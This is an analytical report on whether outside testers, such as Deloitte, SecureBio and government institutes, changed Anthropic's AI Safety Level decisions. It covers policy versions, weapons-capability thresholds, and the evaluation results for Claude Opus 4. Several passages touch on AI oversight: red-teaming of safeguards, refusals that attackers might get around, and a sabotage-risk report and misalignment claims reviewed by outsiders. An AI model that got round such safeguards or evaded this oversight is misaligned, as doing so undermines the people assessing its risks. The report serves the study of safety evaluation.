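# Did outside testers' findings change Anthropic's AI Safety Level decisions?

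## How does Anthropic set a safety level, and where do outsiders come in?

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, has published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023. The RSP is a voluntary set of rules about which protections its models need as their dangerous capabilities grow. Until 2026 the rules were based on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of protections that become stricter as models become more able to help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic tests its major new models before release to decide what protections they need. Some of the evidence comes from outsiders, including biosecurity specialists and government institutes. Whether their findings changed a decision depends partly on who makes it and when outsiders can contribute.

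### Levels and thresholds

Anthropic (2023) modelled its first levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the models available at the time, which might give out some information about bioweapons, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model belonged at ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and act without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

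A second version, in October 2024, limited the term "ASL" to the protections around a model. People had previously used it for a kind of model as well. Capability thresholds now described the abilities that would require stronger protections once a model had them. The protections have two parts. A deployment standard guards against misuse by people who have access to the model, and a security standard guards against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 security should also protect against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and most other attackers without state backing, and ASL-3 deployment safeguards should withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

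The threshold that mattered most in 2025 was CBRN-3. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when Claude Opus 4 came out that May, a model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds in obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A basic background means something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic compares the model's help with what the same people could have done using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no initial specialist knowledge.

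This threshold is less exact than it looks. The summary table in the same document has "create/obtain and deploy" where the appendix has "or", so a model might have to help with the whole route to a weapon or with only a single stage. Anthropic conceded in footnotes that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold and that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. It keeps a confidential list of specific capabilities that would concern it. Someone still has to judge what "significantly" means, and people who have worked on biological weapons defence can do that better than most AI engineers can, which is much of the case for outside testers.

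A model that crossed CBRN-3 needed both parts of ASL-3. The next threshold, CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4. Two further thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, covered models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyberattacks but promised to keep assessing the risk.

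### From test results to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the testing document released with the models, gives the fullest account of how the process worked in 2025.

Anthropic began testing while the models were still in training. It tested several snapshots of each model: some that had gone through safety training, some "helpful-only" versions that had not, and the final release candidates. The helpful-only versions matter because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and a determined user or someone who stole the model might get around the refusal. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. To be cautious, Anthropic compiled the scores of all the snapshots for the assessment, including those of versions it would never release.

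The Frontier Red Team, the group inside Anthropic that looks for dangerous capabilities, wrote up the results in a capability report. A second internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, then independently reviewed and criticised the report. Meanwhile, evidence continued to come in from automated tests, experiments with human participants, and outside experts and institutes. Late in the process, Anthropic consulted external experts on the final results, but it did not name them or report their advice in its account of the decision. The Frontier Red Team then issued its final report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team commented on it.

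Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to see that the company carries out the policy. These two made the determination, Anthropic's term for the formal decision on which level a model requires. Before going ahead, they had to share the determination, the capability report and any internal or external feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic describes the board and the Trust as overseeing the process, but under version 2.2 of the policy neither had to approve the decision on an individual model, though the board could presumably intervene if it objected.

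### Why doubt is enough

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only if it showed that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold, even with improvements that other people might make after release. Anthropic had to map the most likely ways someone could cause harm and produce strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, and to forecast informally how results might change before the next round of testing.

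If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It would then apply ASL-3 and assess the model further to confirm that ASL-4 was unnecessary. Anthropic foresaw in a footnote that there might be a substantial period when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out this risk.

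Anthropic uses rule-out and rule-in tests. A model must fail the rule-out tests before the company concludes that it lacks a capability, while passing a rule-in test would show that it has one. Most tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need experiments on people and are much harder to run. On a set of long virology tasks, for example, a score below 50% counted towards ruling ASL-3 out, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between required more evaluation.

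An outside tester could therefore move a model up a level without proving it dangerous, by finding evidence of risk that Anthropic could not rebut. A reassuring finding carried less weight, because it supported only one part of a case that had to hold as a whole. But the two people applying the rule decided whether that case succeeded, and the policy did not specify how much doubt was too much or require them to share an outsider's doubts.

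### Four kinds of outsider

Some outsiders write tests or grade them. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, supplied a multiple-choice virology test with images. It also helped Anthropic build the long virology tasks just mentioned, along with the consulting firm Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions on biological weapons and graded Anthropic's uplift trial, an experiment in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some with Claude and some with only ordinary internet resources. The grading rubric determines how large the model's help appears, and Deloitte revised its rubric between generations of Claude.

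In expert red-teaming, others question the model directly. For Claude 4, Deloitte staff with long biosecurity experience spent three days talking with versions of the models with and without safety training. Anthropic set no numerical pass mark, but asked for a detailed report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. The two executives had to answer nearly the same question, so the report bears more directly on their decision than any other outside evidence.

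Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, separately tested Claude Opus 4 before release for weapons, cyber and autonomy risks. Anthropic promised them a minimally redacted copy of the capability report. On some subjects, Anthropic depended almost entirely on governments. It ran no specific chemical weapons tests of its own and drew on the two institutes' analysis. For nuclear and radiological risks, it also ran no tests and relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, a part of the US Department of Energy that has been its formal partner since February 2024. Outsiders may have had the most influence on these subjects, which are also the hardest for the public to check. The nuclear agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic,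 and Anthropic does not publish the results.

The last group reviews the finished argument, as the unnamed experts did at the end of the Claude 4 process. METR, an independent non-profit that measures how well AI systems work autonomously, also does this kind of review. Reviewers judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion, which they can do without running any tests.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide the safety level. Outsiders can supply evidence and advice, and in some cases publish criticism, but they have no formal say in the decision, even when one firm fills several roles at once, as Deloitte did.

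### What the rules require of outside input

Anthropic has revised the policy often, and the revisions have changed the role of outsiders. The dates and changes below come from the policy's changelog and the list of versions on Anthropic's website.

| Version | In force from | Change most relevant to levels or outside input |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Sets up the ASLs |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Introduces capability thresholds and capability reports; drops tests fixed in advance |
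| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds CBRN-4 and splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must guard against |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Introduces Risk Reports and rules for external review |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers |
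| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; lets several reviewers divide a report between them |

Version 3.4 appears to be the newest as of early December 2026.

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic committed to working out its biological threat models with leading biosecurity experts and developing the tests with outside specialists. ARC Evals, now called METR, had already advised on the tests for autonomous behaviour. The strongest provision required Anthropic to let world-class experts attack an ASL-3 model, with its safeguards on, for at least many dozens of hours per topic before deploying it. If the experts extracted anything that would significantly help a catastrophic misuse, Anthropic could not release the model. But the experts did not have to come from outside the company, and their attacks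 tested whether the safeguards were good enough, not which safety level the model needed.

Later versions of the policy tied specific findings less closely to specific consequences. Version 2.0 replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that the model was far enough from the threshold. Version 2.2 still required red-teaming of ASL-3 safeguards but did not specify how many hours it should take, how much access testers should have, or what counted as passing.

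Under version 2.2, Anthropic committed to seeking input from external experts while developing and conducting its assessments, but said only that it "may" seek their input before the final decision. It was also supposed to take findings from outside evaluations into account "when available". Anthropic would normally use feedback on the capability report and the executives' conclusions to improve later methods, but for high-stakes issues the two executives would "likely" ask for it before deciding. Anthropic also had to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2, and about once a year it had to commission a third party to check whether it had followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

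### From levels to Risk Reports

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, the company rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy.

The main reason Anthropic gave for the change, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that catastrophic risk depends on what all leading developers do. If a careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The policy therefore separates the protections Anthropic will maintain whatever others do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry and will not promise to meet alone. Williams and Freund record another justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation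 GovAI. Because crossing a threshold could trigger very burdensome protections or even a pause, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Williams and Freund were at first critical of the loss of the pause commitment, but came to view the update as a whole more favourably.

The new system centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, Anthropic describes the threats it has considered, the evidence about its models, and the protections in place. It also estimates the remaining risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models contains eight numbered claims with supporting arguments. Two of these claims are that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Under the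 older policy, an outside finding could help answer a yes-or-no question, and the answer determined a set of protections. Now a finding can weaken one of the eight claims, or move a rating from "very low" to "low", without changing any protections.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains an appendix on ASLs, in which the company still uses the levels to name the protections that its existing models have. It no longer uses them to set protections for future capabilities, because it found a specific list of controls too rigid for that. It prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. ASL-3 therefore remains a working standard, but ASL-4, which Anthropic never fully defined, is no longer the next step up.

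The policy also still has thresholds. Anthropic elsewhere calls the two for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2, though the policy does not use these labels. CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 without its radiological and nuclear parts. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Since Anthropic reworded it in May 2026, a model crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to work on a weapon whose effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. For CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For CB-2, it promises the same strength over a wider range of uses, along with advice to policymakers on detection and response. An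 outside finding that put a model over CB-2 would therefore have a milder automatic effect than one that put a model over CBRN-4 was supposed to have in 2025.

Outside comment has become more formal at the same time. Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report, and the company will "usually" ask trusted external parties for feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

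A full external review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reasonable outside safety researcher could not judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic, and reasons to be candid. They see the report almost unredacted and may publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct, as long as they leave out confidential details.

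The timetable limits how much such a review can affect the decision it examines. The executives approve the report, then pass it to the board and the Trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic intends to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust see the report, but has not committed to this. It also does not have to adopt a reviewer's recommendations. Williams and Freund objected to the narrow trigger in version 3.0 and concluded that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting.

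That trigger may be close. Version 3.4 sets the AI research threshold at the point where models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or where automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold, judging by the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The duty to commission a review applies to the models that a Risk Report covers, so a determination based on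 expected models and overall progress may not trigger it.

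## What would show that an outside finding changed a decision?

An outside finding changed a decision if Anthropic would have set a different level without it. A report that reaches Anthropic's executives before a decision may have no effect, because they can overrule the finding or set it aside. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the finding, but public documents can make one answer more likely than another.

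### Making a difference to the level

This definition borrows from the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes his view that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. To work out what would have happened, Lewis kept the past the same until just before the event, then removed the event. For a safety level, this means keeping Anthropic's own test scores and policy as they stood on the day the finding arrived, and supposing the finding never came.

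Several weaker effects look much like this one. An outside expert and an internal test might each raise enough doubt on its own to require ASL-3, so removing either one would leave the level unchanged. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and a standard example is several assassins shooting the same victim at the same moment.

In the slightly different case of pre-emption, assassin A shoots a dictator, and assassin B, who has also taken aim, holds back on seeing A fire. The dictator would have died anyway, but Lewis still counted A's shot as a cause, because a chain of events leads from it to the death. An outside report could similarly pre-empt one more test by Anthropic that would have reached the same answer. The report would then explain how the decision came about, but it would not have changed the level.

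A finding can also confirm a conclusion Anthropic has already reached. The executives may feel more confident, and they may have been right to ask for a second opinion, but they would have chosen the same level without it.

Sometimes a finding changes only the reasons a company gives for a decision. Christina Boswell, a political scientist, distinguishes two symbolic uses of knowledge from its use in solving problems. Policymakers may use research to strengthen their credibility as sound decision-makers ("legitimising") or to support a particular position ("substantiating"). A company that cites respected biosecurity experts when it announces a decision could be doing either, whether or not the experts influenced the decision.

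A finding can also change the safeguards while the level stays the same, for instance by exposing a gap in a filter that Anthropic then closes. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) summarises a typology by Carol Weiss, in which "instrumental" use means applying research directly to a decision. Closing the gap would be instrumental use, though the decision would be about safeguards rather than the level. This fix might reduce the danger more than a higher level would.

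### An invented example

Suppose a developer must apply the higher of two levels unless the chance that its model has crossed a threshold is below 5%. This example is invented, and Anthropic's policy contains no such percentage.

If an outside tester is three times as likely to write an alarming report about a model that has crossed the threshold as about one that has not, the report should triple the odds that the model has crossed it. The odds are the chance that it has crossed divided by the chance that it has not. If the developer initially put the chance at 3%, the odds would go from 3 to 97 to 9 to 97, a chance of about 8.5%. A reassuring report of the same strength would divide the odds by three.

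| Chance before the report | Outside report | Chance after the report | Level without the report | Level with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Alarming | About 8.5% | Lower | Higher |
| 10% | Alarming | 25% | Higher | Higher |
| 10% | Reassuring | About 3.6% | Higher | Lower |

An alarming report of this strength changes the level only if the developer's initial estimate is between about 1.7% and 5%, so it would affect a developer that starts at 3% but not one that starts at 10%. For a reassuring report, the range is 5% to about 13.6%. To tell whether a finding changed a decision, one therefore has to know what the developer believed beforehand as well as how serious the finding was.

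The alarming report did not change the decision of the developer that starts at 10%, but that developer still had good reason to commission the test, because reassuring results would have led to a lower level.

Suppose that two testers independently send alarming reports to the developer that starts at 3%. Together the reports raise the chance to about 22%. With only one report it would be 8.5%, which still requires the higher level, and with neither it would be 3%, which does not. The two reports together therefore changed the level, although neither was necessary on its own. This assumes that the testers gathered separate evidence. If the second tester had only repeated the first one's work, the second report should not have tripled the odds again.

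It follows from the last row of the table that a reassuring finding can decide the level without attracting notice, because people see only a company releasing a model under its usual protections. Companies have little reason to announce that they nearly applied stricter ones. The question of outside influence therefore applies as much to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-2, as to Claude Opus 4, which it released under ASL-3.

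The example overstates how easily a reassuring finding could decide the level, because it reduces all the evidence to a single number. Anthropic's case for ASL-2 had to hold on every point, so a reassuring finding could decide the level only if it settled the last point still in doubt.

### Four tests for public documents

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If Anthropic settled on a level before it received a finding, the finding cannot have changed that choice. But a report's date can mislead, because testers may share early impressions weeks before they deliver the report. A late finding might also stop a company from reversing a provisional decision. Even a finding that arrived before the decision may have made no difference to it.

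A company might also act on what it expects testers to find. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, gives the example of European farm policy, where the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any reform proposal. The lobbies can then affect a proposal while doing very little. If Anthropic strengthened its protections because it expected criticism from testers, the prospect of outside testing would have changed the decision before testers found anything.

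Disagreement is more informative. Suppose Anthropic's draft favours ASL-2, an outsider argues for ASL-3, and Anthropic then adopts ASL-3. The outsider's argument is an obvious possible cause. Dür describes how two political scientists, Schneider and Baltz, made this kind of comparison for 15 proposed European laws. They measured how far an interest group's preferred outcome was from the lead ministry's initial position and from the final national position. If the second distance was smaller, they took the difference as a measure of the group's influence.

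To do the same for Anthropic, one would need to know its initial position, and usually only the company has a record of that. Anthropic might also have changed its position for another reason, such as its own Alignment Stress Testing team raising the same objection in the same week.

The removal test takes the finding out of the evidence and applies Anthropic's rule to what remains. Under version 2.2, doubt alone was enough for ASL-3, so a decision for ASL-3 would often stay the same without one alarming finding. A decision for ASL-2 was more likely to change when a finding was removed. It also helps to remove all the outside findings together, since a decision can stay the same when either of two reports is removed but change when both are.

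It is easier to tell whether an outside finding changed a decision when the rule for making that decision is exact. A reader can redo the comparison if Anthropic uses a numerical cutoff, as it did for its long virology tasks, but has to guess what two executives making an overall judgement would have concluded without the finding. Guessing is especially hard for the AI research threshold, where Anthropic has said that its assessments are more subjective than it would like.

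It also matters who built or graded a test that Anthropic counts as its own. A virology score may appear among Anthropic's results even though SecureBio supplied the questions, and Deloitte may have written the rubric behind an uplift trial. Someone who removes only the findings labelled as external would leave these contributions in and underestimate outsiders' role. Dür points to a similar error in studies of lawmaking. Interest groups that shape a proposal early don't need to lobby later, so a researcher who watches only the later stages may conclude that the groups had no influence.

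If outsiders wrote a test, they could have influenced the result, but writing a test does not determine which models pass it, and Anthropic might have bought a similar test from someone else. To show that an outsider's test changed the level, one would have to show that a plausible alternative test would have put the model on the other side of the threshold.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

If testers and Anthropic usually reach the same conclusion, that does not establish either that the company listens to the testers or that the testers simply approve what it has already decided. A much larger set of decisions in medicine shows this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes committees of outside advisers, mostly medical and scientific experts, who vote on questions such as whether it should approve a new drug. The FDA does not have to follow their advice.

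Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 advisory committee votes held between 2010 and 2021, or 88%. They gave three possible explanations for this agreement. The advisers may often convince the agency, they may accurately predict what it was already going to do, or the agency may organise the committees in a way that favours the decision it wants.

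Even when a decision follows a change in outside advice, the advice may not have caused it. For six drugs in the study, the committee voted against approval at one meeting and in favour at a later one, and the FDA approved all six after the second vote. The second vote may have influenced the FDA, but if the manufacturer had submitted better evidence between the two meetings, that evidence could have persuaded the committee and the agency separately. Similarly, a striking result from a new Claude model could alarm Anthropic's staff and its outside testers at the same time.

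The political theorist Brian Barry called the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the increase in that probability if you do try "decisiveness". A tester who recommends ASL-3 to a company that has already settled on it is lucky in this sense. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, object that what looks like luck can be power, because powerful people often shape what others do without deliberately intervening. Business owners, for example, constrain politicians simply by carrying on their business. Similarly, if the testers' past advice shaped how Anthropic thinks about biological risk, their agreement with Anthropic now might be a sign of influence. But Anthropic chooses its contractors, and may have chosen people who already saw the risks as it does.

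We learn even less from agreement if the outsider could not look closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that third-party assessors often lack the access they need to assess risk. A review of company policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave Anthropic's policy 50% for replication by third parties, because the company promised to publish key materials but did not require outsiders to replicate its results. An outsider who reads Anthropic's results and agrees with its conclusion has usefully checked the reasoning but added no new evidence about the model.

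Asking the people involved does not settle the question either. Dür notes that lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while decision-makers tend to deny being influenced. An AI company may be tempted to do the opposite and credit outside experts, because that makes its decision look well checked.

### What unpublished capability reports hide

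The board and the Trust see the full capability report, but under version 2.2 Anthropic promised the public only summaries without sensitive details. There are good reasons to keep the details of weapons tests secret, but a summary can also leave out harmless facts, such as when each finding arrived and which level an early draft recommended. Without these facts, it is hard to apply the timing and disagreement tests. Dür warns that researchers who find a gap like this may take it as evidence of no influence, when they only lack sources.

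The full report might not settle the question either. Its purpose under the policy was to present the case that the model was far enough from the threshold and to recommend what to do about deployment, not to record how the executives decided.

Anthropic has published more at least once. Its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models (Anthropic, 2025) has some redactions but includes reviews by METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress Testing team. According to the report, it covers evidence up to August 20, 2025, and Anthropic finalised it on October 26. Readers can therefore compare Anthropic's argument with METR's criticism and put both in chronological order, although no safety level depended on the report.

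European regulators may learn more than the public does. Developers that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, must tell the EU's AI Office whether and how input from independent external evaluators informed the decision to release a model. They must also give the office any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. They may redact only what national security laws require. The code dates from July 2025, two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

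In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators who work inside a company, with access similar to an employee's, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company would then publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report on its progress. This proposal would suit other outside testing too. Readers could see which changes followed a recommendation, although they would still need to know whether the company had already planned them.

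## What did outside testers find in Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4?

Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a biological weapon. They also saw some improvement in Claude Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. The British and American government institutes also tested Opus 4 before Anthropic released it on May 22, 2025, but their results remain unpublished.

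Nearly everything else the public knows comes from the system card, which describes seven pieces of evidence on whether the models could help people with a basic scientific education acquire a biological weapon. That was the main question in choosing between ASL-2 and ASL-3. Outsiders contributed to all seven by writing questions, grading answers, taking part in an experiment or questioning the models, but Anthropic ran most of the tests and decided what the scores meant.

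Most of the tests concern long tasks with many steps. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a companion report on the new safeguards, attributes this focus to advice from specialists at Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere. They had told the company that a model would add to the danger mainly by helping someone repeatedly over a long period, since single facts are often easy to find elsewhere.

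### A two-day planning exercise

The uplift trial came closest to measuring this kind of help. Anthropic hired participants through the companies SepalAI and Mercor and put them in groups of 8 to 10. Participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards, including its research tools and its extended thinking mode, in which it reasons for longer before answering. Anthropic gave no hints about how to use any of these resources. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that covered the key steps.

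The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated the uplift, the ratio of each assisted group's score to the control group's, as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, the figure for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53. All participants made critical errors. Anthropic's later article *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) added that people with access to the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group.

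Anthropic's threat analysis had set the acceptable limit at an uplift of 2.8, with significant additional risk at 5 or more. Both models scored below 2.8. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for ASL-3, but it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, which scored close to the limit.

With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, so the Opus 4 group was seven points short. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that the upper line, five times the control score, would be 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, no model could have reached that line against this control group. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. It also gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it. If this means a gap of 80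 points between the groups, it would also have required a score above 100%. In a June 2025 post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) called the trial's thresholds absurd.

The groups were also small, with roughly nine people in each. Anthropic gave margins of ±13 points for the control and Opus 4 groups and ±11 points for the Sonnet 4 group, but it is unclear whether these are the uncertainty in each average or the spread among participants. If they are the uncertainty in each average, the true uplift could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3 for Opus 4 and from about 0.8 to 4.4 for Sonnet 4, so either model could be above or below the 2.8 limit. If they are the spread among participants, each average is uncertain by only about four points, and the range is about 2.0 to 3.3 for Opus 4 and 1.3 to 2.2 for Sonnet 4. The trial would then separate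 the two models, because only the range for Opus 4 includes the limit.

Even then, the comparison is flawed because the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. The company called the results initial and planned more tests, but did not expect those tests to change its decision.

Few other companies had run a human uplift trial. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run one, though Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial by Meta for its Llama 3 model.

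### From a written plan to a laboratory

Anthropic described text-based trials as much weaker proxies for real situations, where making a weapon also takes materials, persistence and practical skill. It used an unpublished probabilistic model to translate uplift scores into real-world risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME magazine that this kind of modelling suggested a user might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He also said that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the new Claude model was dangerous.

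There was little laboratory evidence in May 2025. Anthropic had run a pilot in 2024 with eight people, some using Claude and some only the internet, and saw no sign that Claude helped. But the tasks were fairly basic, and everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that a lack of hands-on experience might be less of a barrier than many experts had thought, but accepted that the study was too small to be conclusive. It then helped fund a larger one through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

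That study appears to be Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), conducted between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks that together represent a virology workflow. The models came from several companies and included the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those using only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant amount, and was more likely to get through the intermediate steps. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

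For work on a computer, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to several leading models beat a control group on seven of eight benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Anthropic's planning exercise is more like computer work than laboratory work, so its 2.53 figure probably overstates how much Opus 4 would have helped a novice in a laboratory. Neither study was available when Anthropic chose the levels.

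### Deloitte's three days with the models

In the expert red-teaming, Deloitte staff worked through weapons scenarios with Claude, looking for where it would help an attacker overcome an obstacle and where it would fail. Anthropic wanted to know whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm.

Anthropic published only a few sentences about the outside testers' findings. Opus 4 answered questions on some bioweapons topics more accurately and completely than earlier models. The red-teamers noted "substantially increased risk" in certain parts of the acquisition pathway, but the model still performed poorly in other key parts. Sonnet 4 had improved in some areas, but the red-teamers did not think this was enough to increase harm. Overall, they found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

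For Sonnet 4, this is close to a direct "no" to Anthropic's question. The finding on Opus 4 is harder to interpret. An attacker has to complete every stage of the process, so a model that helps greatly with one stage may add little to the overall danger if it fails at the next. But it may add a great deal if most people would otherwise have given up at the stage it helps with. Deloitte's full report presumably covers this, but Anthropic has not released it, and the published summary does not include a yes or no on Opus 4.

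According to Anthropic, the critical errors would have prevented success for "many actors", but some people might have noticed and corrected them. An experienced biologist could do this more easily than a novice, but the ASL-3 threshold is about people with only basic training.

Anthropic also wrote in the system card that "several" of its external red-teaming partners found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. In the companion report on safeguards, Anthropic wrote "some" instead, and it did not name these partners or explain the difference. Deloitte's staff are the only named red-teamers on the ASL-3 question, while a separate, unnamed expert tested whether the models needed ASL-4. The partners' remark is the strongest published sign that outsiders saw a real jump in ability, but readers can't tell how many people held this view or whether they were talking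 about biology.

Besides giving its opinion, Deloitte graded the planning trial, wrote the knowledge questions and helped to build the long virology tasks, so it was involved in four of the seven pieces of evidence. If its specialists worried too much about one stage of the process and too little about another, that bias could affect all four. SecureBio contributed to three, including the virology tasks.

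### Tests that outsiders helped to write

SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped build the two long virology tasks, which covered complex processes for acquiring a virus. The model worked as an agent, taking many steps on its own with software tools, and had to complete every subtask accurately to succeed.

On the first task, Anthropic reported the best result from five attempts, which was 0.83 for Opus 4 and 0.55 for Sonnet 4. On the second, it reported pass@5, which is normally the chance that at least one of five attempts will succeed. Opus 4 scored 0.72 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.635. Anthropic's threshold for ruling ASL-3 in was 80%, and its threshold for ruling it out was 50%. Opus 4 was above the 80% threshold on the first task and between the two thresholds on the second. Sonnet 4 was between them on both tasks.

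Anthropic wrote that the results for Opus 4 increased its concern, while Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in threshold. Sonnet 4 did score below that threshold, but Anthropic was trying to rule ASL-3 out for that model, and scores between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds called for additional evaluation. The other tests may have provided it, but Anthropic did not say which ones did. In the companion report, Anthropic stated that Sonnet 4 "did not approach" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

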